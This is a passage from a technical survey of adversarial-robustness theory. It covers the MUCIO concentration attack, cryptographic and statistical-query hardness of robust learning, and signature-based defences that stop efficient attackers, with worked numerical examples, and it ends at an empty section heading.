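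The attack runs in polynomial time, but the proven bound on its running time grows as n¹², which is 10²⁴ for 100 coordinates. The theorem rules out a defence that relies on attacks taking more than polynomial time, but it does not give attackers a practical tool.

### Why the method fails for accurate classifiers

When the error rate ε is small, the random walk starts close to 0. With ε = 1%, the running chance starts at 0.01, so λ√n must be well below 0.01. In general, the attacker must use a λ proportional to ε/√n, which makes the bound on the number of changes proportional to √n/ε. Once ε is below about 1/√n, the bound exceeds n, the total number of coordinates, so the guarantee is worthless.

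To succeed on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the attack needs at most (2/ε)·√(n·ln(2/δ)) changes on average. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 920 changes if the classifier errs on half of all inputs, and 4,600 if it errs on a tenth. If it errs on 1%, the bound is 46,000, more than four times the number of coordinates. The attack may need far fewer changes on particular error regions. It would need a few hundred on the threshold region, for example, but the proof doesn't guarantee that in general.

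The gap mattered because standard learning algorithms can achieve error rates that shrink polynomially as the training set grows, as Etesami and colleagues point out. So a defender could still hope that a sufficiently accurate classifier was safe from efficient attackers.

### MUCIO: judging changes by their ratio

Etesami and colleagues closed this gap in 2019 with an algorithm called MUCIO, short for "multiplicative conditional influence optimizer". It makes the same pass through the coordinates but measures how much each value multiplies the running chance instead of how much it adds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

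1. Raise: if some value would multiply the running chance by at least e^λ, use that value.
2. Rescue: otherwise, if the value already in x would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less, replace it with the best value available.
3. Keep: otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

To see the difference, suppose the classifier errs on every four-bit string with at least three ones, which is 5 of the 16 strings, or 31.25%. The attacker starts from 0100 and uses λ = 0.76, the best choice by a formula derived below. It therefore raises when a value would multiply the running chance by at least 2.14, and rescues when the original value would multiply it by at most 0.47.

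| Bit | Original value | Running chance before | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | MUCIO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31.25% | 12.5% | 50% | rescue: change to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% | keep 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 100% | keep 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | rescue: change to 1 |

The result is 1101, which the classifier gets wrong. It took two changes, the fewest possible, since 0100 has a single one.

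On the same input, the additive rules with λ = 1/√4 = 0.5 would fail. Keeping the first bit at 0 lowers the running chance by 18.75 percentage points to 12.5%, which is too small a drop to trigger a replacement. The second bit raises the chance to 25%. The third lowers it to 0, again a drop of less than 50 points, and no later bit can raise it. A smaller λ would prevent this but require more replacements.

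With exact values of the running chance, MUCIO never gets stuck like this. Any value that would take the running chance to 0 triggers a rescue, because it would multiply the chance by 0. The attack therefore always ends at an error.

### Giving up when the chance gets too small

In practice the attacker has to estimate the running chance by sampling, which is hard when the chance is small. If only one random completion in a billion leads to an error, the attacker needs about a billion samples to see one error. In MUCIO, the attacker therefore aborts on an input if the running chance would fall below e^(−τ)·ε, for a chosen number τ.

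The attacker rarely gives up, because the rules prevent the running chance from dropping suddenly. A coordinate that the attacker keeps can reduce the logarithm of the running chance by at most λ, and the average reduction is much smaller, at most λ²/2. A large total drop would require an unusually unlucky series of coordinates, and Etesami and colleagues bound the probability of such a drop with Azuma's inequality, a standard result about random walks of this kind.

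If the error rate ε and the permitted failure rate δ are both at least 1/nᵏ for some fixed k, the floor is also at least one over a polynomial in n, and the attack runs in polynomial time. The polynomial is again large. With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, the formula gives τ ≈ 21 and a floor of about 8 × 10⁻¹². An attacker who wanted reliable estimates down to that floor would need more than 100 billion samples for each.

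### Counting the changes

The proof that MUCIO makes few changes tracks ln(1/p), where p is the running chance. This quantity starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at ln(1) = 0, so it falls by ln(1/ε) in total.

Each coordinate that the attacker overwrites contributes at least λ to this fall, again compared with leaving it to chance. The coordinates it keeps can work against it, but only slightly. Suppose a fair bit multiplies p by either 1.03 or 0.97. The average of p doesn't change, but the average of ln(1/p) rises by 0.00045, because the logarithm penalises a loss a little more than it rewards an equal gain. This is 0.03²/2, and in general the average rise is at most λ²/2 per coordinate. If T is the number of coordinates the attacker overwrites, then

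λ·E[T] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε),

where E[T] is the expected value of T. Dividing by λ gives E[T] ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2. A small λ makes the first term large and a large λ makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/n), which gives

E[T] ≤ √(2n·ln(1/ε)).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, λ is about 0.03 and the bound is about 303 changes. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises the bound only to 526, although the attack takes longer because errors are harder to find by sampling.

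The figure of 303 is twice the bound of 152 on the average distance to an error, partly because the proof counts a coordinate as overwritten whenever MUCIO raises, even if x already had the chosen value. Uniformly random bits already have that value half the time, so the expected number of real flips is at most about 152. A typical string needs 116 to reach the threshold region.

On that region, MUCIO changes no bits at first. Setting the first bit to 0 would raise the running chance only from 1% to about 1.027%, and MUCIO would intervene only if the chance rose to at least 1.031%. As long as the region remains out of reach, each remaining bit affects the chance more as fewer are left, and the attacker begins to intervene.

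A few inputs can need many more changes than the average. Etesami and colleagues also prove that the probability of overwriting k or more coordinates is at most e^(nλ²−kλ)/ε. In the running example, this bound is 1% for k = 607. The table compares the guarantees, ignoring small corrections for sampling errors.

| Guarantee for n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1% | Changes |
|---|---|
| An error exists near 99% of inputs, for uniformly random bits | 234 |
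| An error exists near 99% of inputs, for any product distribution | 303 |
| MUCIO, on average | 303 |
| MUCIO, for 99% of inputs | 607 |
| Additive rules, on average, to succeed on 99% of inputs | 46,000, which exceeds n |

MUCIO comes within a constant factor of what an unbounded adversary can guarantee. With a budget of 607 changes, adversarial risk and computational risk are both close to 100%, so limiting the attacker's time gives the classifier almost no protection. With smaller budgets it might give some, because the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier for which an unbounded adversary succeeds on half of all inputs with 117 changes while efficient adversaries need 200.

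### Coordinates with different costs

MUCIO also works for the weighted Hamming distance, where changing coordinate i adds its weight αᵢ to the distance and the squares of the weights add up to n. It replaces λ with λαᵢ in its rules, so changing a coordinate with a larger weight must bring a larger improvement.

Suppose half of the coordinates have weight 1.4 and the other half have weight 0.2. The squares are 1.96 and 0.04, which average 1 as required. With λ = 0.03, the attacker changes a coordinate of weight 1.4 only if this multiplies the running chance by at least about 1.043, but a factor of 1.006 is enough for a coordinate of weight 0.2. The same potential argument applies, and the expected total weight of the changed coordinates is still at most 303.

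A coordinate's weight may depend on the values of the coordinates before it. Talagrand's existence theorem allows the weights to depend on the whole input, but Etesami and colleagues did not find an efficient algorithm for that case.

### Gaussian inputs

Many theoretical models use normally distributed (Gaussian) coordinates. MUCIO already covers this case under Hamming distance, but an attacker may want to limit the total size of the changes instead of their number.

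Etesami and colleagues handle the ℓ₁ distance by converting the problem into bits. The number of ones among n fair bits approximately follows a bell curve, so they represent each Gaussian number by n bits with a matching number of ones. The attacker converts x into n² bits, runs MUCIO on them, and converts the result back. The conversion must turn random Gaussian inputs into nearly uniform bits and vice versa. A small change to the bits must cause only a small change to the numbers, and converting an input to bits and back must return nearly the same input.

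For 10,000 standard Gaussian numbers there are 100 million bits, and MUCIO flips roughly 30,000 of them. Each flip moves one number by about 0.02, so the total change is several hundred, while the absolute values of the numbers add up to about 8,000. In general, the ℓ₁ distance is again on the order of √(n·ln(1/(εδ))).

The result for the ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ₂, is much weaker. An adversary with unlimited computation needs a distance on the order of √(ln(1/(εδ))), which doesn't grow with n. The efficient attack needs about n^(1/4), times logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, n^(1/4) is 10, while an adversary with unlimited computation can raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by moving inputs a distance of at most 2.33. So for Gaussian inputs under ℓ₂, this method doesn't rule out a computational defence against small changes, but it doesn't show that one exists either.

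### Why the attacker has to look far away

MUCIO searches for an error close to x, but most of its queries are far from x. At the first coordinate, for example, every random completion is an almost entirely new input. Etesami and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker can rely on querying only inputs close to x.

Any attack that queries only inputs within its budget can be made non-adaptive, meaning that its queries don't depend on earlier answers. The attack succeeds as soon as one of the queried inputs is an error. Until then every answer is "not an error", which the attacker could have assumed in advance, so it could have chosen all its queries before making any.

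To show that non-adaptive attacks fail, Etesami and colleagues choose a secret random sign aᵢ for each coordinate. Each coordinate xᵢ is +1 or −1, and the error region contains every x for which a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ is zero or less. This region includes about half of all inputs. With a million coordinates, an input outside it often has a sum of around 1,000. Each correct flip lowers the sum by 2, so someone who knows the signs needs only about 500 flips to reach the region.

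An attacker that doesn't know the signs can't tell a helpful flip from a harmful one. If it flips 1,177 coordinates, MUCIO's average budget for an error rate of one half, nearly half of the flips are harmful. The helpful flips have to outnumber the harmful ones by 500, which has probability below 10⁻⁴⁵. This probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, so a polynomial number of guesses isn't enough. The proof covers every non-adaptive attacker whose queries stay within a distance of n^(1−c), for any constant c > 0.

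MUCIO succeeds because random completions reveal the signs indirectly. When many coordinates are random, the total is often close to zero, so fixing a single coordinate measurably changes the error rate. A defence that refused to answer queries far from genuine inputs would keep this information from a black-box attacker. An attacker with white-box access could run its own copy of the classifier, but it would still need to know the true labels.

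### When some coordinates are frozen

The theorem extends to frozen coordinates by a short argument. Split an input into its frozen part z and its k free coordinates. Because all coordinates are independent, fixing z doesn't affect the distribution of the free ones, which still have a product distribution. Let ε(z) be the error rate when the attacker holds z fixed and redraws only the free coordinates. If ε(z) is at least ε, the attacker can run MUCIO on the k free coordinates alone, and the expected number of changes is at most

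√(2k·ln(1/ε)).

With 2,500 free coordinates and an error rate of 1% on the free part, this is about 152. If a fraction 1 − η of frozen parts satisfy the condition and MUCIO fails with probability at most δ on each of them, the attack succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − η − δ of all inputs.

The condition on ε(z) can fail for most frozen parts. An overall error rate of ε guarantees only that ε(z) ≥ ε/2 for at least a fraction ε/2 of frozen parts, because otherwise the average would be below ε. If the overall rate is 1%, that could be as few as one frozen part in 200. In the earlier example of a classifier that errs exactly when seven frozen bits are all 1, ε(z) is 1 for one frozen part in 128 and 0 for the rest.

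Freezing can also make errors much rarer without removing them. In the threshold region with 7,500 of the 10,000 bits frozen, a typical frozen part has 3,750 ones. An error then requires at most 1,134 ones among the 2,500 free bits, where 1,250 are expected, and this happens about 1.6 times in a million. The bound on MUCIO's average is then 258 changes, and the attacker still needs only about 116 real flips. But the attacker now has to draw about 600,000 completions to see one error at the start.

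### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the true label of every random completion it checks. If the labels come from human judgement, someone would have to label an enormous number of artificial inputs. Existing labelled data stops helping once the attacker has fixed a few dozen coordinates, because no genuine example is likely to match them all.

The attacker can avoid this problem by aiming to change the prediction instead of causing an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also works for this goal, even if the attacker wants a particular label. The target is then the set of inputs that the classifier gives that label, which the attacker can recognise by querying only the classifier. With MUCIO and 10,000 coordinates, reaching a label that the classifier gives to 10% of inputs takes at most about 215 changes on average. For a label given to 0.1% of inputs,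 the bound rises only to about 372, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of one over the label's share of inputs.

But √n changes may be enough to alter the true label as well. Suppose the true label of a 10,000-bit string is 1 when it has at least 5,000 ones and 0 otherwise. The classifier is correct except on strings with at most 4,884 ones, which it labels 1, so its error rate is about 1%.

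- A string with 4,960 ones has the true label 0. Removing 76 ones takes it into the error region, where the true label is still 0 and the classifier outputs 1. This is a successful attack by any definition.
- A string with 5,040 ones has the true label 1. Removing 156 ones also takes it into the error region, but the classifier outputs 1 both before and after. Only the true label has changed.

Both attacks succeed under the theorem's definition, because the classifier ends up wrong in each case. Under the stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues, which requires the true label to stay the same, only the attack on the string with 4,960 ones would count. These theorems don't guarantee in general that an attack will meet the stricter definition, which seems a more serious weakness than the size of the polynomials. If both true labels are common, concentration itself implies that most inputs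 lie within about √n changes of an input with the other true label.

The theorem also limits what tamper detection can achieve. The attacker can aim for inputs that the classifier mislabels without flagging. If these make up a non-negligible share of random inputs, MUCIO finds one near almost every input. If the classifier flagged every input it would otherwise mislabel, there would be no such inputs to find.

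### Images are not independent pixels

If the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph were independent, and a classifier had an error rate of 1%, MUCIO would need to change at most about 168 of them on average, less than half of the usual ℓ₀ budget of 360. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so these values are not independent. The attack's random completions, made of independent pixels, would look like television static, and a classifier's error rate on static is a poor predictor of its error rate on photographs.

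Etesami and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for dependent coordinates, in which the attacker interferes while the input is still being generated. After each change, the later coordinates follow their distribution given the changed ones. If the attacker turned the first row of a photograph from sky to ceiling, the remaining rows would show a room. An attacker who starts with a finished photograph has to alter those rows itself, and every pixel it changes counts toward the size of the perturbation.

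Designers can also add dependence between coordinates to protect a classifier. The theorem does not cover Garg and colleagues' construction based on digital signatures, because a signature depends on the message it signs.

Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs are concentrated in some other way. They mention that if a smooth process turns random Gaussian numbers into images, results about Gaussian inputs could carry over. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates how concentrated several standard image collections are by searching for half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary) that lie far from most of the data. The estimates allow for classifiers much more robust than existing ones, and the paper concludes that concentration should not be considered the main cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability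 to attack.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption another way. They scaled the same high-resolution images down to various smaller sizes to vary the number of coordinates while keeping the content the same. As the resolution increased, the images of each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of all possible images. Concentration theorems usually assume that each class is spread much more evenly.

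One such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, applies even to classifiers that make no mistakes. For inputs in a cube with sides of length 1, a change of ℓ₂ length r is enough to fool the classifier on all but a fraction U·e^(−πr²)/(2πr) of a class, where U is the highest probability density of that class. With r = 2 and an evenly spread class, for which U = 1, the exception is about three inputs in ten million. If the class is squeezed into a small region and U is 10 million, the fraction exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this happens when classes become exponentially concentrated in small regions.

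Yet as the resolution increased, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. This held for a variety of networks, including some with extra protection. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

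## 2018 to 2019: robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently

A classifier might also be easy to fool because nobody could have trained a better one in a reasonable time. In that case, computation limits the learner instead of the attacker. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known training method produced vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation even with plenty of data, or a good algorithm exists but hasn't been discovered. They gave evidence against the data explanation and constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle.

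### Enough data but not enough time

Suppose a learner has a list of 2¹⁰⁰ candidate classifiers, one of which correctly classifies every input the attacker can reach. The learner discards a candidate as soon as some permitted change to a training example makes it err. A candidate with an adversarial risk of at least 10% remains on the list after 702 random examples with probability at most 0.9⁷⁰², or about 8 × 10⁻³³. Across the whole list, the chance that any such candidate remains is below 1%.

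The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Bubeck and colleagues prove a version that allows the best candidate a small error rate, and extend it to continuous families of tasks. But checking candidates one by one is infeasible when there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

One proof that robust classifiers can't always be learned efficiently applies to algorithms in the statistical-query model. Such an algorithm has no access to individual examples. Instead, it chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. For instance, a query can return the fraction of inputs that have label 1 and a positive third coordinate. Answering one query to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples, because the number needed grows as 1/τ². Most known learning algorithms fit this model, including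 stochastic gradient descent.

The hard task has two classes that agree on many averages. In a one-dimensional example, the first class takes the values −1 and 1 with probability ½ each, and the second takes −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, just like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for the first class and 3 for the second. Every value in one class is at least 0.73 away from every value in the other, so a classifier can distinguish the classes even if an attacker moves each value by up to 0.36.

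Bubeck and colleagues use more values, so that more averages agree, and blur each value slightly. They then hide several such lines in random directions of a d-dimensional space, with ordinary Gaussian noise in every other direction. With any single query, the learner can detect only a tiny fraction of the possible hiding places, so it needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise. Yet on the order of d examples contain enough information to find a classifier that is robust to changes of any fixed length.

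In the construction so far, the learner can't find any useful classifier, robust or not. Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can move inputs slightly further than ρ can erase the difference, so the learner must still find the hidden lines to get a robust classifier.

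Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was also hard for algorithms that don't work through statistical queries, such as nearest neighbour, but couldn't prove it. In *Continuous LWE* (2020), Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved hardness for a close variant in which the layers of data are equally spaced. They showed that an efficient algorithm for this variant would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) strengthened this with a direct reduction from learning with errors (LWE), a standard cryptographic problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors.

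### Telling random strings from pseudorandom ones

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already built another task directly from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The task's two classes are the generator's outputs and truly random strings.

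An unbounded classifier can separate them robustly because outputs are rare. A generator that stretches 50 bits to 100 has at most 2⁵⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so at most one string in 14 million lies within five bit flips of an output. A classifier that labels a string "output" when it is within two flips of an output is therefore almost always right, even if an attacker flips two bits.

With an ordinary generator, no efficient classifier would work. Bubeck and colleagues therefore chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo N, the product of two large primes. Their version takes square roots instead. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs. Learning to do so from examples would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that squares modulo N are hard to recognise without knowing N's factors. An extra coordinate containing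 the label again makes ordinary learning easy.

The paper describes the classifier that knows the primes as both efficient and highly robust. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this claim. The known test for outputs needs part of the string to be unaltered. If an attacker has flipped some bits, the only known efficient remedy is to try undoing every possible set of flips, which takes polynomial time only when the number of flips is constant. Degwekar and colleagues closed the gap with an error-correcting code and needed only a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist.

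### One construction, step by step

Their construction uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns a string x into a single bit. Anyone with the secret key k can compute it quickly. Its values look like independent coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key, even one that has seen many of them. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

To produce an example with label 0, the challenger picks a random x and encodes the message (x, F_k(x)) with the error-correcting code. For label 1, it flips the last bit of the message before encoding. In both cases, it then puts the unencoded label at the front.

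Suppose x = 101 and F_k(101) = 1, and the code simply repeats each bit three times.

| Stage | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1011 | 1010 |
| Encoded, with the label in front | 0 111 000 111 111 | 1 111 000 111 000 |
| After the attack | 0 111 000 111 111 | 0 111 000 111 000 |

The attacker removes the easy copy of the label by setting the front bit to 0, which takes at most one flip. The other copy is in the last bit of the message, but F_k(x) masks it. Someone with the key ignores the front bit, decodes the rest, computes F_k(101) = 1 and compares it with the last bit. The label is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. With a better code of length m, this classifier still works after m/8 flips.

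A learner without the key can work out F_k(x) for every x in its training data, because those examples come with their labels. For a new x it has nothing to go on. Suppose an efficient learner nevertheless produced a classifier that was right on 60% of attacked inputs. Someone trying to break F_k could then:

1. ask for the values of F_k on many random strings and use them to make training data;
2. run the learner on these data;
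3. pick a new x and a random bit c, encode (x, c), and put a 0 in front;
4. guess that F_k(x) = c if the classifier answers 0, and that F_k(x) = 1 − c if it answers 1.

The string in step 3 has exactly the same distribution as an attacked example, so the guess is right 60% of the time. Nobody can correctly guess a truly random function's value on a new string more than half the time. The learner would therefore have distinguished F_k from a random function, which contradicts the assumption.

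The result depends heavily on which coordinates the adversary can change. If the adversary couldn't change the front bit, a classifier that read only that bit would withstand any change to the others. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty comes from learning F_k, not from the perturbation. The task proves that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning, but it's a poor model of photographs because no single pixel in a photograph contains the label.

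### When no efficient robust classifier exists

A small change to the construction makes robust classification infeasible even for someone who knows everything about the task. Degwekar and colleagues replace F_k with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. Once the attacker erases the front bit, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than chance, although an unbounded classifier can still decode the message and compute g(x).

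This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because most functions are this hard to compute. But generating the examples is as hard as classifying them. To avoid this, Degwekar and colleagues use a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. The challenger picks z first, then encodes f(z) together with a single bit of information about z that is hard to recover from f(z). The challenger can produce this pair easily, but checking whether someone has flipped the bit is hard.

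They also give a task in which the perturbation itself causes the difficulty. Inputs with label 0 satisfy a hidden set of linear equations over bits, and inputs with label 1 are strings that satisfy the equations but then have every bit flipped. From unaltered examples, a learner can quickly recover the equations and even generate new examples of both classes. But once an attacker flips a few random bits, an efficient learner can do no better than guess, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard. Learning parity with noise is the problem of recognising strings that almost satisfy a hidden set of such equations.

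A robust classifier needs a secret set of sparse equations, each involving an odd number of bits. For example, the strings might have 8 million bits, with a million secret equations of 331 bits each. An unaltered string with label 0 satisfies all the equations, and one with label 1 violates them all, because flipping an odd number of bits changes their parity. Each bit almost certainly appears in at most 331 equations, so an attacker who flips 1,000 bits can affect at most 331,000 of the million equations, and a majority vote still gives the right label.

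If the attacker can flip a tenth of the bits, a classifier with unlimited computing power still succeeds by finding the nearest unaltered string. Under the stronger assumption that the noisy problem stays hard even if the solver can first do unlimited computation on the equations, no efficient classifier succeeds.

### Hard tasks yield cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. One-way functions exist if an efficient program can generate the data, some classifier is right at least 90% of the time whatever the attacker does, and a single efficient attacker keeps every efficient learner to at most 60% accuracy.

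The proof uses the distributions of the two classes after the attack. These must be far apart because the robust classifier can distinguish them, but no efficient algorithm can do so reliably. By a known theorem, any such pair gives a one-way function. If someone can also generate fresh examples and produce the task together with its robust classifier, the task gives a form of public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit by attacking an example with that label, and the receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier.

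Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised if ordinary image classification gave rise to public-key encryption. They tentatively conclude that, for natural tasks, whenever a robust classifier exists, an efficient learner can probably find one too. Their theorem gives this conclusion only limited support, because it covers tasks where a single attacker defeats every learner, whereas real attackers usually adapt to the classifier they face. They don't know whether tasks where defeating each learner may take a different attacker also yield one-way functions.

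### When the examples say too little

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studied learners that lack information rather than computation. If an attack counts as successful when it reaches the error region, allowing the attacker to flip even one bit can make robust learning impossible. For example, if the first two bits always agree in the data, no number of examples will reveal which one determines the label, and an attacker can exploit this by flipping one of them.

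Their main example avoids such awkward data by using uniformly random strings of n bits as inputs. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which requires every bit in a given list to be 1. Polynomially many examples are enough to learn a robust classifier if the attacker can flip at most a constant times log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

For example, suppose two rules each have a list of 40 bits, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0 under both rules. About half the bits on each list are already 1 in a typical string, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can satisfy one rule on at least half of all inputs, almost always without satisfying the other. The two rules then give the altered string different labels, and any classifier is wrong under at least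 one of them. For one of the two rules, the attack therefore succeeds on about a quarter of inputs or more, whatever the learner does.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) shows that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with the attacker's budget, which is the number of flips allowed. For two rules with lists twice as long as the budget, there is an even chance that about 360,000 examples are all labelled 0 under both rules when the budget is 10 flips. When the budget is 20 flips, the same is true of about 380 billion examples.

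Unlimited computation doesn't help the learner here, because the examples don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Label queries do help, since n well-chosen ones identify a monotone conjunction exactly. For the pseudorandom function, unlimited computation would help, because the examples contain enough information to identify the key, but more labels don't make finding it feasible.

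Gourdeau and colleagues also simplified the computational result. They take any hard ordinary learning problem, repeat each input bit many times and append the label. The appended label makes ordinary learning trivial, but robust learning stays as hard as the original problem. The result assumes only that hard learning problems exist, which may be a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

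### Positive results up to 2026

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, in the worst case over data distributions and kinds of perturbation. This doesn't contradict Gourdeau and colleagues, because the two papers define success differently. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the original input's label, and require the learner only to do about as well as the most robust classifier in a given family. If the family contains only the rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit", an attacker who can flip one bit can make either rule wrong on every input, so any learner meets the requirement.

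Their method trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability ½, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. They count each round of robust training as a single step, however long it takes. Marro and Lombardi's second-level hardness result concerns this kind of step, so the theorem removes the shortage of data but does not make robust learning fast.

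Results on running time are also encouraging for Gaussian inputs. A standard learning method fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts its sign. The resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of x₁·x₂·…·x₁₀₀ changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero. About 55% of Gaussian inputs have a coordinate within 0.01 of zero, so a change that small is enough to flip their labels.

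Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, show how to avoid this with little extra computation. They assume that some reasonably accurate classifier has at most a fraction Kr of inputs within distance r of its boundary, for every r. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is almost as accurate and has at most a constant times Kr of inputs within distance r of its boundary. For small enough r, the algorithm's running time nearly matches the known lower bound for statistical-query algorithms that need only be accurate.

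Checking how much a polynomial can vary within a ball is NP-hard in general, so Lange and colleagues have the learner fit a polynomial with an extra coordinate for the distance an attacker can move. A condition on the polynomial's slopes then gives an easily computed bound on the variation. For fixed K and a fixed accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions. This doesn't conflict with the earlier hardness results, because their data only resemble Gaussian noise or consist of specially encoded bits.

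### What this means for attackers

Bubeck, Gourdeau, Lange and their colleagues counted an input as vulnerable if an adversarial example exists nearby, even if nobody could find it. Degwekar and colleagues rejected this definition for their hardness results, arguing that adversarial examples matter less if they are too hard to find. They required that an efficient attacker be able to find them, and in their tasks the attack is as simple as erasing one bit or flipping a few at random.

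Other tasks might not be as easy to attack, because a proof that every efficient learner leaves errors near most inputs does not provide a method for finding those errors. Garg and colleagues made errors harder to find by adding digital signatures to tasks with vulnerable classifiers. Efficient attackers then succeed much less often than unbounded ones.

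## 2019 to 2020: classifiers that only an unbounded attacker can fool

If secure digital signatures exist, a classifier can have adversarial examples near most inputs and still be safe from efficient attackers. Garg and colleagues proved this with a method that works for any classifier h on bit strings. Suppose h errs on a fraction α of unaltered inputs, and an unbounded adversary who may flip b bits succeeds on a much larger fraction β. The method appends extra bits to every input, and the new classifier checks them before answering. Its error rate on unaltered inputs is still α. Efficient attackers can raise this rate by only a negligible amount, even with a budget far above b, while an unbounded adversary with a budget slightly above b succeeds on at least a fraction β.

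Suppose h classifies black-and-white images of 784 pixels and errs on 2% of them. But for 90% of images, flipping some set of at most 20 pixels causes an error.

### Signing the input

A digital signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a secret signing key and a matching public verification key, the second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to check a signature. Genuine signatures always pass this check. An efficient attacker who knows the verification key and has seen a signature on one message of its choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message.

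Leslie Lamport's one-time scheme builds such signatures from any one-way function f. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random strings, r₀ and r₁, and publishes f(r₀) and f(r₁) as the verification key. The signer then reveals r₀ to sign a 0 or r₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the key, but an attacker who has seen only r₀ would have to invert f to sign a 1. Longer messages need one pair of strings per bit.

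In the simplest version of the construction, the challenger signs every image x with the same secret key and appends the signature σ. The classifier outputs h(x) if σ is valid and the tamper symbol otherwise. An attacker can't change the label by changing only the signature, and if they change the image, they need a new signature, which is hard to produce without the secret key.

This version has several problems. The classifier needs the verification key, but in the usual definition of learning, the learner receives only labelled examples. If designers could pass on extra information, they could pass on a robust classifier instead. Only someone with the signing key can generate examples. And if an attacker obtains other signed images, it can submit one that is close to x and that h labels differently, without forging anything.

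### A fresh key for every input

Garg and colleagues solve these problems by generating a new pair of keys for each example and attaching the verification key to the input. Anyone can now generate examples, and the classifier contains no secrets. A signature copied from another image fails because it belongs to a different key.

But the attacker can now generate its own keys, sign an altered image and replace the attached key. If signatures have 100 bits and keys have 256, this takes at most 20 + 100 + 256 = 376 changes.

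To prevent this, the challenger encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the key after a limited number of changes. Suppose the code expands the 256-bit key to 10,000 bits and tolerates changes to any 1,000 of them (10%). Repeating each key bit 39 times would give a block of about the same length, but flipping 20 copies of the same bit would change that bit of the decoded key. A good code avoids this by spreading the information about each key bit over the whole block.

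The attacker may still change any bit of the input, including the bits that encode the key. But the decoder always recovers the original key after at most 1,000 changes, so the key is effectively frozen. A restricted metric, by contrast, forbids any change to frozen coordinates.

| Bits added to each image | Efficient attacker | Unbounded adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 changes are enough | 20 changes are enough |
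| Signature and plain key | 376 are enough | 120 are enough |
| Signature and encoded key | 1,000 are not enough | 120 are enough |

The table is based on the assumption that an efficient attacker can easily find the 20 pixels to flip in an unsigned image. If it is allowed enough changes, the attacker can also defeat the encoded key by replacing it with its own. The encodings of two unrelated keys typically differ in about 5,000 of their 10,000 bits, but the attacker needs to change only about 4,000 because the decoder corrects the other 1,000. With the changes to the image and signature, the total is about 4,100.

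### Why 1,000 changes fail and 120 succeed

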